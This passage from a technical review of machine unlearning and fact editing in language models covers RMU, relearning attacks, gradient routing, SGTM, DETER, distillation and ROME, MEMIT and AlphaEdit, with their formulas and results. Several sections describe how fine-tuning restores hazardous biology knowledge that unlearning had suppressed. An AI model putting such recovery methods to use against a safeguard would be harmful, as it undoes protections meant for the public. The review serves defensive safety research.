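E means an average over the text. In the first term, x_f is unwanted text and h(x_f) is the activations it produces at one chosen layer of the model being trained. The vector u has a fixed random direction, and c sets its length. This term is smallest when every token of unwanted text produces the same meaningless vector, which gives the later layers no usable information. In the second term, x_r is ordinary text and h₀ gives the frozen model's activations at the same layer. This term is zero when ordinary text produces the same activations in both models. The number α sets how much the second term counts.

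Li and colleagues used biology papers as the unwanted text and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They didn't train on the WMDP questions, so the score could fall only if the effect of training on the papers carried over to the questions. They also found that changing the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. Circuit breaking, described earlier, is a similar method that turns activations away from their original direction instead of pushing them towards a fixed vector.

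RMU damaged knowledge of harmless neighbouring subjects, including virology, and removed introductory knowledge of computer security. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites three recent benchmarks on which standard methods still struggle to suppress hazardous answers without damaging related harmless expertise.

### The order of training changes the result

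Gradient ascent uses only the forget set, so it cannot take account of how the model reached its current weights. Yu and colleagues proved that this matters in a simple case, linear regression with more weights than data points. They considered two models that train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and then unlearn the same examples by gradient ascent. Once unlearning has run for long enough, the squared distance between their predictions is at least a constant times

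(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where t is the number of unlearning steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on the forget set and the initial difference between the models. If ρ were 0.05, this factor would reach about 17,000 after 100 steps. The two models therefore can't both stay close to a single retrained model.

The team then tested five language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made it unlearn one dataset, a set of refusals to unsafe requests. With gradient ascent, all five models forgot the refusals most slowly when they came last in training. In the eight-billion-weight Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals came first and by 2.9 when they came last. The effect of unlearning on mathematics scores also differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

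This makes unlearning hard to predict for anyone who downloads a model without knowing its training history. The proof doesn't cover methods such as RMU and gradient difference, which also use text representing knowledge the model should keep. The experiments concern refusals learned in fine-tuning rather than facts learned in pretraining.

### Why a low score does not prove removal

RMU scrambles the activations at one layer and leaves most of the weights unchanged, so the knowledge could still be in the model. Li and colleagues looked for it with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions, and on the other half the probes did only slightly better than chance. This suggests removal but doesn't prove it, because a probe can't detect knowledge that is still in the weights but no longer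 reaches the activations.

Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a stricter standard in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Suppose a model should forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer completely, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which year the training text gave. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.

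Nobody can calculate that for a large model, so they devised a test. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century, and split them into five groups of 157 questions. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, fine-tuned it on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. The fine-tuning never supplied the answers to the fifth group, so any answers the model recovered must have already been in its weights.

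Deeb and Roger measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods they tried: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. In those tests, the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other questions. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem on the historical dates, where most of the accuracy came back even after RMU had reduced performance on other questions to 25%.

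Unlearning left most of the knowledge in the model, although the recovery rate slightly overstates how much was recovered because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% and the unlearned one 57%, the recovery rate would be 88%. Correcting both scores for guessing among four options would lower it to 80%.

The test can prove only that knowledge is still there, not that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried a partial version of this by making a model hide certain people's birthdays while keeping similar ones. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, then quickly returned to 83% after retraining.

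### Relearning from harmless text

Fine-tuning can restore forgotten facts even if the text doesn't contain them or is about something else. Deeb and Roger restored a model's ability to answer one category of MMLU questions by training it on other categories. A common explanation was that the text restores forgotten knowledge because its topic is related. Results on BLUR, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, seemed to confirm this, since closely related text restored the most knowledge.

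Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that comparison flawed because the related and unrelated datasets were different sizes, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When the team used the same number of steps for every dataset and took the best result from any point in training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as passages about the characters.

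They suspected that sentence form mattered more, and tested this on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the full set, they made it unlearn ten authors and checked whether it could still give their full names. They then fine-tuned it on either other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, or questions about different authors' full names, worded the same way as those in the check.

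Training on questions in the same form restored far more than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though such questions can contain the missing name, while questions in the same form restored names after only a few updates.

The reason seems to be that unlearning suppressed the wrong part of the answer. Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and keywords (the name itself), and compared the average loss on each:

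loss ratio = loss on template ÷ loss on keywords

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the standard phrase faster than the name. Any text containing that phrase could restore it, and the name then came back too.

The proposed remedy is to have GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning. The loss ratio then settled near 1, and the names didn't come back after 50 unlearning steps. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which did less damage. Its answers to questions about the other authors scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct answers, instead of 0.10. That is still a large loss for a model trained on those answers.

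### Partly reversing the erasing step

Language models are too complicated for anyone to read a fact directly from the weights, so Kodama, Cohen and colleagues studied networks with only two layers in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026). They trained these networks to recognise whether a set of true-or-false variables satisfied a logical formula, such as "A, B, C and D are all true, or E, F, G and H are all true". Each group of variables represents one concept, and a researcher can see in the first layer's weights how the network encodes it.

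The team erased one group until the network no longer detected it, then trained the network only on the other groups. After gradient ascent, the erased group returned in 46% of runs within 60 passes through the data. It returned in 83% of runs after another method, which trains a copy of the network further on the erased group and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. It never returned after distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one on permitted data only. Gradient ascent had left the encoding of the erased group almost identical to the original, while the distilled network had a new encoding.

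Kodama and colleagues tested whether the recovery came from random drift during fine-tuning, which might undo such a small change, or from training on the other concepts, which might pull the weights back towards their old values. They measured what share of the weights' movement during recovery lay along the line of the erasing step. This share averaged between 0.96 and 1.00 when the network trained on unrelated data. Random movement would average about 0.42 for a group of four variables, so drift is a poor explanation.

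The weights for groups that nobody had tried to erase moved in the same way, which suggests that training restores the old encoding as a whole. But a network this small doesn't work with sentences or topics, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in large models.

### A defence that targets minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation across the forget set. Unlearning mainly changed these components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change.

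Their approximate theory gives the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses in component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the component's variance, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a positive constant. When fine-tuning has reversed 95% of the change in one component, it has reversed only 3% of the change in a component with a hundredth of the variance. The high-variance components represent features that many texts share, so fine-tuning on almost any similar text restores them.

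Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore subtracts the dominant components and the average direction from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts mainly on what remains. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP breaking, which makes the output of each layer's MLP perpendicular to the original output. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient before each update. For evaluation, they used Deeb and Roger's test, in which the model retrains on some facts and answers questions about others.

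| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | not measured |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
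| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MCU alone barely helps on biology, lowering the score after retraining by about one point. MCU and CIR together lower the score by eight points for RMU and three for MLP breaking. CIR accounts for most of the improvement in MLP breaking and also prevents most of the drop in MMLU score.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which makes MCU look more effective than it is. In the RMU models with CIR, adding MCU narrowed the gap by about 12 points, but four of those points came from a higher score before retraining. Differences of one to three points could also be due to chance, since Deeb and Roger report a margin of error of up to 5.5 points for their version of the test. Still, MCU lowered the score after retraining in all twelve matched comparisons across three datasets. Removing the same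 number of random or middle-ranking components worked less well, which supports the idea that unlearning is most vulnerable to retraining in the dominant components.

The best result, 26.4%, is close to chance and much better than Deeb and Roger's 2024 result. But it doesn't show that unlearning now matches filtering, because Xiao and colleagues retrained their models on other facts, while O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the unwanted papers themselves. Nobody has yet trained a model unlearned with the new method on the unwanted papers and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data.

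### Naming what to forget

All these methods need a forget set, and the person who writes it may not know what the model has memorised. Someone who wants a company's model to forget their private details can list those details, but can't see which of them are in the weights. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the list is wrong.

Researchers took 20 invented people from TOFU and divided 15 facts about each person into three groups of five. The model had learned the first two groups but not the third. The researchers ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, first with a request to remove only the first group and then with a request to remove the first and third.

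| Average probability of the correct answer | Before | Request omits learned facts | Request also includes unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other people | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the removal request listed only some of the facts about a person, the model forgot the omitted facts about as much as it forgot facts about other people. The model had become worse in general, and forgetting the listed facts didn't carry over to the rest. So if a request omits someone's home address, that address remains about as exposed as the address of someone the request doesn't cover.

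Adding unknown facts to the request hardly improved the forgetting of the requested ones, but it did far more damage elsewhere. For a small step, the effect of unlearning a set F on the loss for another set D is approximately

change in loss on D ≈ η (g_F · g_D)

where g_F and g_D are the gradients on the two sets. The more these gradients point the same way, the more D suffers. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient on facts the model had learned overlapped little with the gradient on other people's facts. The gradient on unknown facts overlapped with it heavily, apparently because there was no specific memory for it to act on.

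One proposed method builds the forget set from the model's own output. A program repeatedly prompts the model about a person and keeps the claims that appear consistently in its answers. This preserved more of the model's other abilities than other ways of building a forget set without the training data. However, the method finds only what the prompts bring out, and it also keeps any false claims that the model repeats consistently.

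Even a correct list of facts to remove may be too short, because some facts follow from others. A model that has forgotten who Ben's mother is can still work it out if it knows that Ben is Ada's son. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested unlearning methods on invented family relationships. Even when removing a single fact, every method either left the model able to deduce it from other facts or harmed the model's general performance.

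### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

In many of these experiments, researchers first teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then remove them. This lets them control what the model knows, but the results may not apply to facts from pretraining. When Deeb and Roger used random birthdays taught by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of their three methods, compared with at least 88% for facts from pretraining. Blind guessing would produce a rate of about 25% if the original model answered every question correctly, so little of the removed knowledge had returned. The third method, RMU, had a high recovery rate even on the birthdays.

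In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared unlearning applied directly to a pretrained model with unlearning after an extra round of fine-tuning on the facts to be forgotten. Their benchmark, DUAL, has 28,600 facts from Wikidata, a public database, with a measure of how well known each one is. With the extra round, forgetting was smoother and retention of other knowledge was 10–50% higher. Direct unlearning was unstable, and the model tended either to relearn the facts or to lose much of its other knowledge.

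A developer could use this by teaching a model the unwanted facts again just before removing them. But smoother forgetting doesn't show that the model has lost what it learned in pretraining, and Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The results on TOFU, including the success of rewording the questions, may therefore overstate how well a developer could remove knowledge of dangerous biology or anything else a model learned in pretraining.

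## Does suppressing a subject during pretraining work better?

Filters miss some documents about a subject, and unlearning tends to leave the subject encoded in the weights. Several research groups have therefore tried to suppress the subject during pretraining. One approach confines it to a part of the model that the developer can delete afterwards. Another trains the model against it at regular intervals throughout pretraining.

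### Confining a subject to removable weights

In ordinary training, any token can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed restricting this for text with a label such as "virology". In simplified form, the training program multiplies the gradient g by a mask m before it updates the weights:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η (m × g)

The mask has one entry per weight, usually 0 or 1. The labelled text doesn't update weights whose entry is 0, so it changes only a small reserved region. The model still uses all its weights to predict the next token. When training ends, the developer deletes the region and whatever training has stored there.

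A developer with such labels could filter out the labelled text. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing also works on text about the subject that has no label, through an effect they call absorption. Suppose a virology article is unlabelled. The reserved region has already learned features from labelled articles that help predict this one too. The model makes smaller errors on the article as a result, so training pushes the other weights less towards learning the subject from it.

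They found signs of this in a model with 303 million weights. They routed only the token "California", sending its updates to a single entry in the activations that pass between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", although they had not routed those tokens.

A more direct test used a small model and a set of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When only some of the forest stories had labels, routing suppressed the subject more than filtering did, even after the team retrained each model on 64 forest stories. When all of them had labels, filtering held up best after retraining. Routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of text routed.

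The team compared routing with a design that gives each layer two separate subnetworks, one for labelled forest stories and one for everything else. Deleting the forest subnetwork worked only when every forest story had a label. When some labels were missing, the other subnetwork had to learn from the unlabelled forest stories alone, without the forest subnetwork. This fits the explanation of absorption, which requires the reserved region to help predict unlabelled text.

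### Removing Spanish and biology with SGTM

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserved one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a few dozen other units in every layer. The training program then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text with a confident label for the unwanted subject updates only the reserved weights.
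- Text that is confidently about something else passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole model normally.

The original method blocks part of the gradient on its way back through the model, which also distorts the updates to the weights that should learn. SGTM computes the full gradient before discarding the unwanted updates.

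In the first experiment, the team trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled and measured how much the rest of the model learned from them:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

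With all the masks turned off, the team then checked which of the finished model's weights new text would change. Spanish text produced much stronger updates to the reserved weights than English text, which supports absorption. But Spanish is probably an easy case, since almost every word identifies the language. SGTM did somewhat worse on English than filtering did.

The second experiment was more realistic. The team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The team compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

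To make the losses easier to interpret, they expressed them as equivalent amounts of training computation, much as Rathi and Radford later did. A penalty of 95% means the model does only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 5% of the computation.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
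| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filters improved general knowledge because the team replaced the removed articles with more text on other subjects. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects much less than the strict filter did. However, it damaged that knowledge considerably more than the weak filter did, while removing only slightly more biology knowledge.

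Shilov and colleagues measured durability by fine-tuning each model on a mixture that was half biology, until its loss on biology text matched the unfiltered model's. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles activations after training, took 50 steps. SGTM and the strict filter each took 350, and the weak filter took 325. Methods that act during pretraining therefore share the roughly sevenfold advantage over RMU. When the researchers compared SGTM with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, SGTM lasted about as long as the weak filter.

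The case for SGTM thus depends more on labels being imperfect than on durability. SGTM could also produce two models from one training run, a complete one for approved users and a restricted one for everyone else. The version that erased biology best was unsuitable for this because it had learned biology poorly even before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

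*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, isolates virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in an 800-million-weight model. The paper reports that isolation improved with model size in tests on models of up to 5 billion weights.

### Training against the removed text

Filtering discards the unwanted documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead used some of them during pretraining to push the model away from the subject. They wanted to suppress medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 113 million to 1,030 million weights on educational web pages, after ranking the pages by medical content and removing the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens.

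This cut was deliberately broad. In a test, it caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. The suppression steps therefore used only the most medical quarter of the removed text, where 94% of the documents were medical. Every 50 pretraining steps, the model was trained for one step of gradient ascent on this text, at five times the ordinary learning rate, or three times for the largest model. Ordinary training on the filtered corpus then continued and repaired much of the damage to other subjects. The extra steps added about 2% to the computation.

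Training programs usually smooth each update with running averages of past gradients. In the smallest model, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 when the two kinds of step shared these averages, compared with 0.57 when each kind had its own. Sharing them did not improve durability.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned every model on medical papers from PubMed, a public database. The table shows how many million training tokens each model needed to predict new PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did before fine-tuning.

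| Weights | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

DETER lasted longest at every model size, and its lead grew as the models got larger. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models that they had already filtered, so their figures show that RMU made filtering last 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, but not whether RMU or filtering lasts longer alone. Shilov and colleagues compared the two separately and found that filtering lasted at least six times as long.

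The best evidence that timing matters comes from the 521-million-weight models. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished filtered model, using the same medical documents and an extra term to protect other text. This increased the number of fine-tuning tokens by only 6%, while suppression during pretraining increased it more than thirteenfold.

The methods did modest damage to neighbouring knowledge at the largest size. The next table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct answers, compared with the unfiltered model.

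| Method, 1,030 million weights | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

An increase of 0.59 means the model gives a typical token of the correct biology answer about 55% of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. Filtering alone reduces this to about 64%, so suppression adds fairly little damage. Suppression was less selective in the smallest model, where the loss on biology questions rose by 1.01 with DETER and by 0.49 with filtering alone. Starting suppression later in pretraining made it more durable, but at 521 million weights it also harmed performance on biology more.

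DETER's lead over token filtering is less secure than it looks in the first table. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two largest models well beyond the point where they matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text. By the end, DETER still scored lower than document filtering on medical questions, as intended, but no lower than token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

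### Why one filter lasted 3,000 times longer than another

Filtering looks very fragile in these results. When fine-tuned on text about the missing subject, the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered model after 0.10 million tokens. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, also fine-tuned on text about the missing subject, were still behind an unfiltered model after about 300 million.

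Glarou and Jaggi used about 41,000 tokens per fine-tuning step, so 0.10 million tokens amount to two or three steps. A model is very unlikely to learn medicine in that time, but it could pick up the style of medical papers, which differs from that of educational web pages and affects the loss on every sentence.

Their results support this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the filtered 521-million-weight model's loss on medical questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. When it caught up on PubMed text, the difference was 1.54. It had learned to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model without getting any better at answering medical questions. The same happened at the two smaller sizes for which they report this comparison.

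O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy on biology questions, where a familiar style helps much less. The choice of measure probably explains part of the gap, though nobody has tested both measures on both sets of models. Style doesn't fully explain DETER's advantage, because its 521-million-weight model was still 2.32 behind on medical questions when it caught up on PubMed text.

Text loss doesn't always make filtering look weak. When Shilov and colleagues measured it, their filtered models needed 85 to 92 million biology tokens to catch up, roughly two-thirds of the 137 million or so that the unfiltered model had read. Their pretraining and test text both came from Wikipedia, so the models had little new style to learn. This fits the explanation, but the two studies also differ in subject and in how they fine-tuned the models. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that restored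 each model fastest, which can make any safeguard look weaker.

Model size is a less likely explanation. O'Brien and colleagues used models almost seven times as large as the largest in the DETER study and trained them on far more text. The gap shrinks from about 3,000-fold to about 110-fold when measured as a share of pretraining. But in the DETER study, larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens to catch up, and Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of pretraining. Nobody has run the same test on models with between 1 and 7 billion weights to see whether this trend reverses.

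The breadth of the subject could matter too. Medicine overlaps with biology, nutrition and public health, so a model still learns much of its vocabulary from a filtered corpus. The specialised biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed may consist more of separate facts that a model has to learn one by one. None of these studies tested this by filtering a broad subject and a narrow one from the training data of otherwise identical models. The Wikipedia experiment is some evidence against breadth as the main cause, because it removed all of biology and the effect of filtering still lasted for tens of millions of tokens.

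Even comparisons within one subject vary between studies. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token removal lasted almost nine times as long as document filtering on medicine, while Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two in somewhat smaller models. DETER's 20-fold lead could change as much in another setting. That figure also depends on filtering lasting only two or three steps, so half a step more or less would change it to about 17 or 26.

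O'Brien and colleagues' questions are the more relevant test for a developer who wants to keep specific facts out of a model.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

A developer with a finished model can no longer change how it learned. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, therefore tried moving the model's behaviour into new weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token v:

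loss = Σᵥ p_teacher(v) · log [p_teacher(v) / p_student(v)]

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

They first trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. The English-only model served as the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and a model that began with random weights. Both came to match the teacher almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. The team then fine-tuned both students on Korean. The formerly bilingual student learned it quickly, while the one that began with random weights took about as long as the teacher, which had not been trained on Korean.

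The two students had given nearly the same answers beforehand, so no one could have told from those answers which one still had Korean in its weights. The result also explains why unlearning can fail to last even when it gets the output exactly right. Kodama and colleagues found the same advantage for a new network in their much smaller experiments.

In practice, a developer has no perfectly filtered teacher, but can use an unlearned model instead. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, and each time the student resisted relearning much better than its teacher. Some students resisted it almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

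Distillation resembles filtering because the student, like a filtered model, never trains on the actual next tokens of the unwanted text. It receives that text as input but learns to copy the teacher's suppressed predictions. The developer doesn't have to label the whole corpus, because unlearning in the teacher needed labels for less than 0.01% of it. But any fault in the teacher passes to the student. On arithmetic, after unlearning with RMU, the teacher had only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, and its student resisted relearning less well than the students from the other methods.

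Training a student from scratch takes a great deal of computation. Lee and colleagues reduced it by damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them through distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher α made the model more resistant, but repairing it took longer. At the strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering on the language and arithmetic tasks with 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining.

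Results on dangerous knowledge were weaker. The method made the two-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 relearn the WMDP material more slowly, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly five points on average. Other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to pretrain it. Developers who already distil large models into cheaper ones could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

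## How precisely can one fact be edited in the weights?

Replacing one fact, such as the name of Tarnwick's mayor, may take only a short calculation, whereas suppressing a whole subject takes thousands of documents. Three of the main methods for replacing facts, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, are based on the same idea of how a model stores them.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies a token's activations by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the input to W as a key k and its output as a value v:

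v = Wk

The key represents the subject, such as Tarnwick, and the value represents what the model associates with it. The layer adds the value to the token's activations, and later layers use it to predict the answer. W has no separate entry for each fact. All the pairs share the same numbers, and the theory treats W as the matrix that fits them best, with the smallest total squared error:

Σ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖²

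The keys in real models overlap, so an edit to one subject also shifts the output for others. If all the keys were at right angles to one another, a developer could change one value without affecting the rest.

### The ROME update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) first computes the key by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random openings and averaging the input to W at the name's last token. It then uses gradient descent to find a value vector that makes the model give the new answer, keeping the weights fixed. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "Tarnwick is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes Tarnwick as a town.

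The last step is to find a change D to the matrix so that (W + D)k = v, with as little effect as possible on other keys. Because W already fits the old pairs best, adding D raises their total squared error by exactly

Σ ‖Dkᵢ‖² = trace(D C Dᵀ), where C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

C records which directions ordinary keys use, and Meng, Bau and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Minimising this error under the condition Dk = v − Wk, with a Lagrange multiplier, gives D the form a(C⁻¹k)ᵀ for some vector a. Putting that back into the condition fixes a:

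D = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The same formula gives the side effect on any other key q:

Dq = (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every affected key therefore moves along the same line as the edited one, by an amount that depends on its overlap with k.

### Storing many facts with MEMIT

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to store thousands at once. It drops the condition that the new value must be exact and minimises the error on old and new facts together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the gaps between the desired and current values, the solution is

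D = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. When this number is larger, the edit protects old facts better but stores the new ones less completely.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). It computes target activations for the last of these layers, then edits the layers in order. The first edit closes a sixth of the gap between the current and target activations, the second closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last edit closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each edit because changing one layer alters the keys in the next.

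### Protecting other keys with AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (2024) multiplies the weight update D by a projection matrix P, which removes the part of the update that would act on protected keys. For a protected key q, Pq = 0, so the update DP leaves the output for q unchanged.

A two-dimensional example shows what this costs. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every output starts out equal to its key. The edit should change the value for k = (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a correction of (0, 1). ROME's update is then

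D = (0, 1)ᵀ(1, 0)

The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 with k, so its output moves by 0.6 × (0, 1), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4). To protect this key, the projection is P = I − qqᵀ with q = (0.6, 0.8), which gives Pk = (0.64, −0.48). Dividing by kᵀPk = 0.64, so that the edit still succeeds exactly, produces

D = (0, 1)ᵀ(1, −0.75)

| Key | Original output | After ROME | With (0.6, 0.8) protected |
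|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.25) |

The projection moved the side effect to a different key. ROME had left (0, 1) unchanged, but the protected update shifts it by (0, −0.75). The update is also 25% larger, and it would grow without limit as the protected key came closer to k. Protecting a second independent key would make any edit impossible, because the keys in this example have only two dimensions. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 dimensions, which leaves far more room for edits, but each protected direction still takes up some of it.

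With C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would change the output for k to (1, 0.5), only halfway to the target. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that the three methods solve versions of one problem. ROME gives the new facts unlimited weight, AlphaEdit gives the old facts unlimited weight, and MEMIT lies in between.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

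Meng, Bau and colleagues chose the layer for ROME by causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and added noise to the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, and the feed-forward parts contributed much more there than attention did. ROME edits also generalised best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

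*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact. It found that edits often work equally well in layers that tracing does not highlight, according to the summary in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026). Causal tracing is therefore a poor guide to where a developer should edit a fact.

The model's structure probably explains this. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a later layer receives much the same information whichever earlier layer supplied it. Tracing shows where information passes through, but an edit can add new information at many points. Meng, Bau and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, changing an answer at one layer is weak evidence of where the model had stored it.

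### Rewordings, neighbours and consequences

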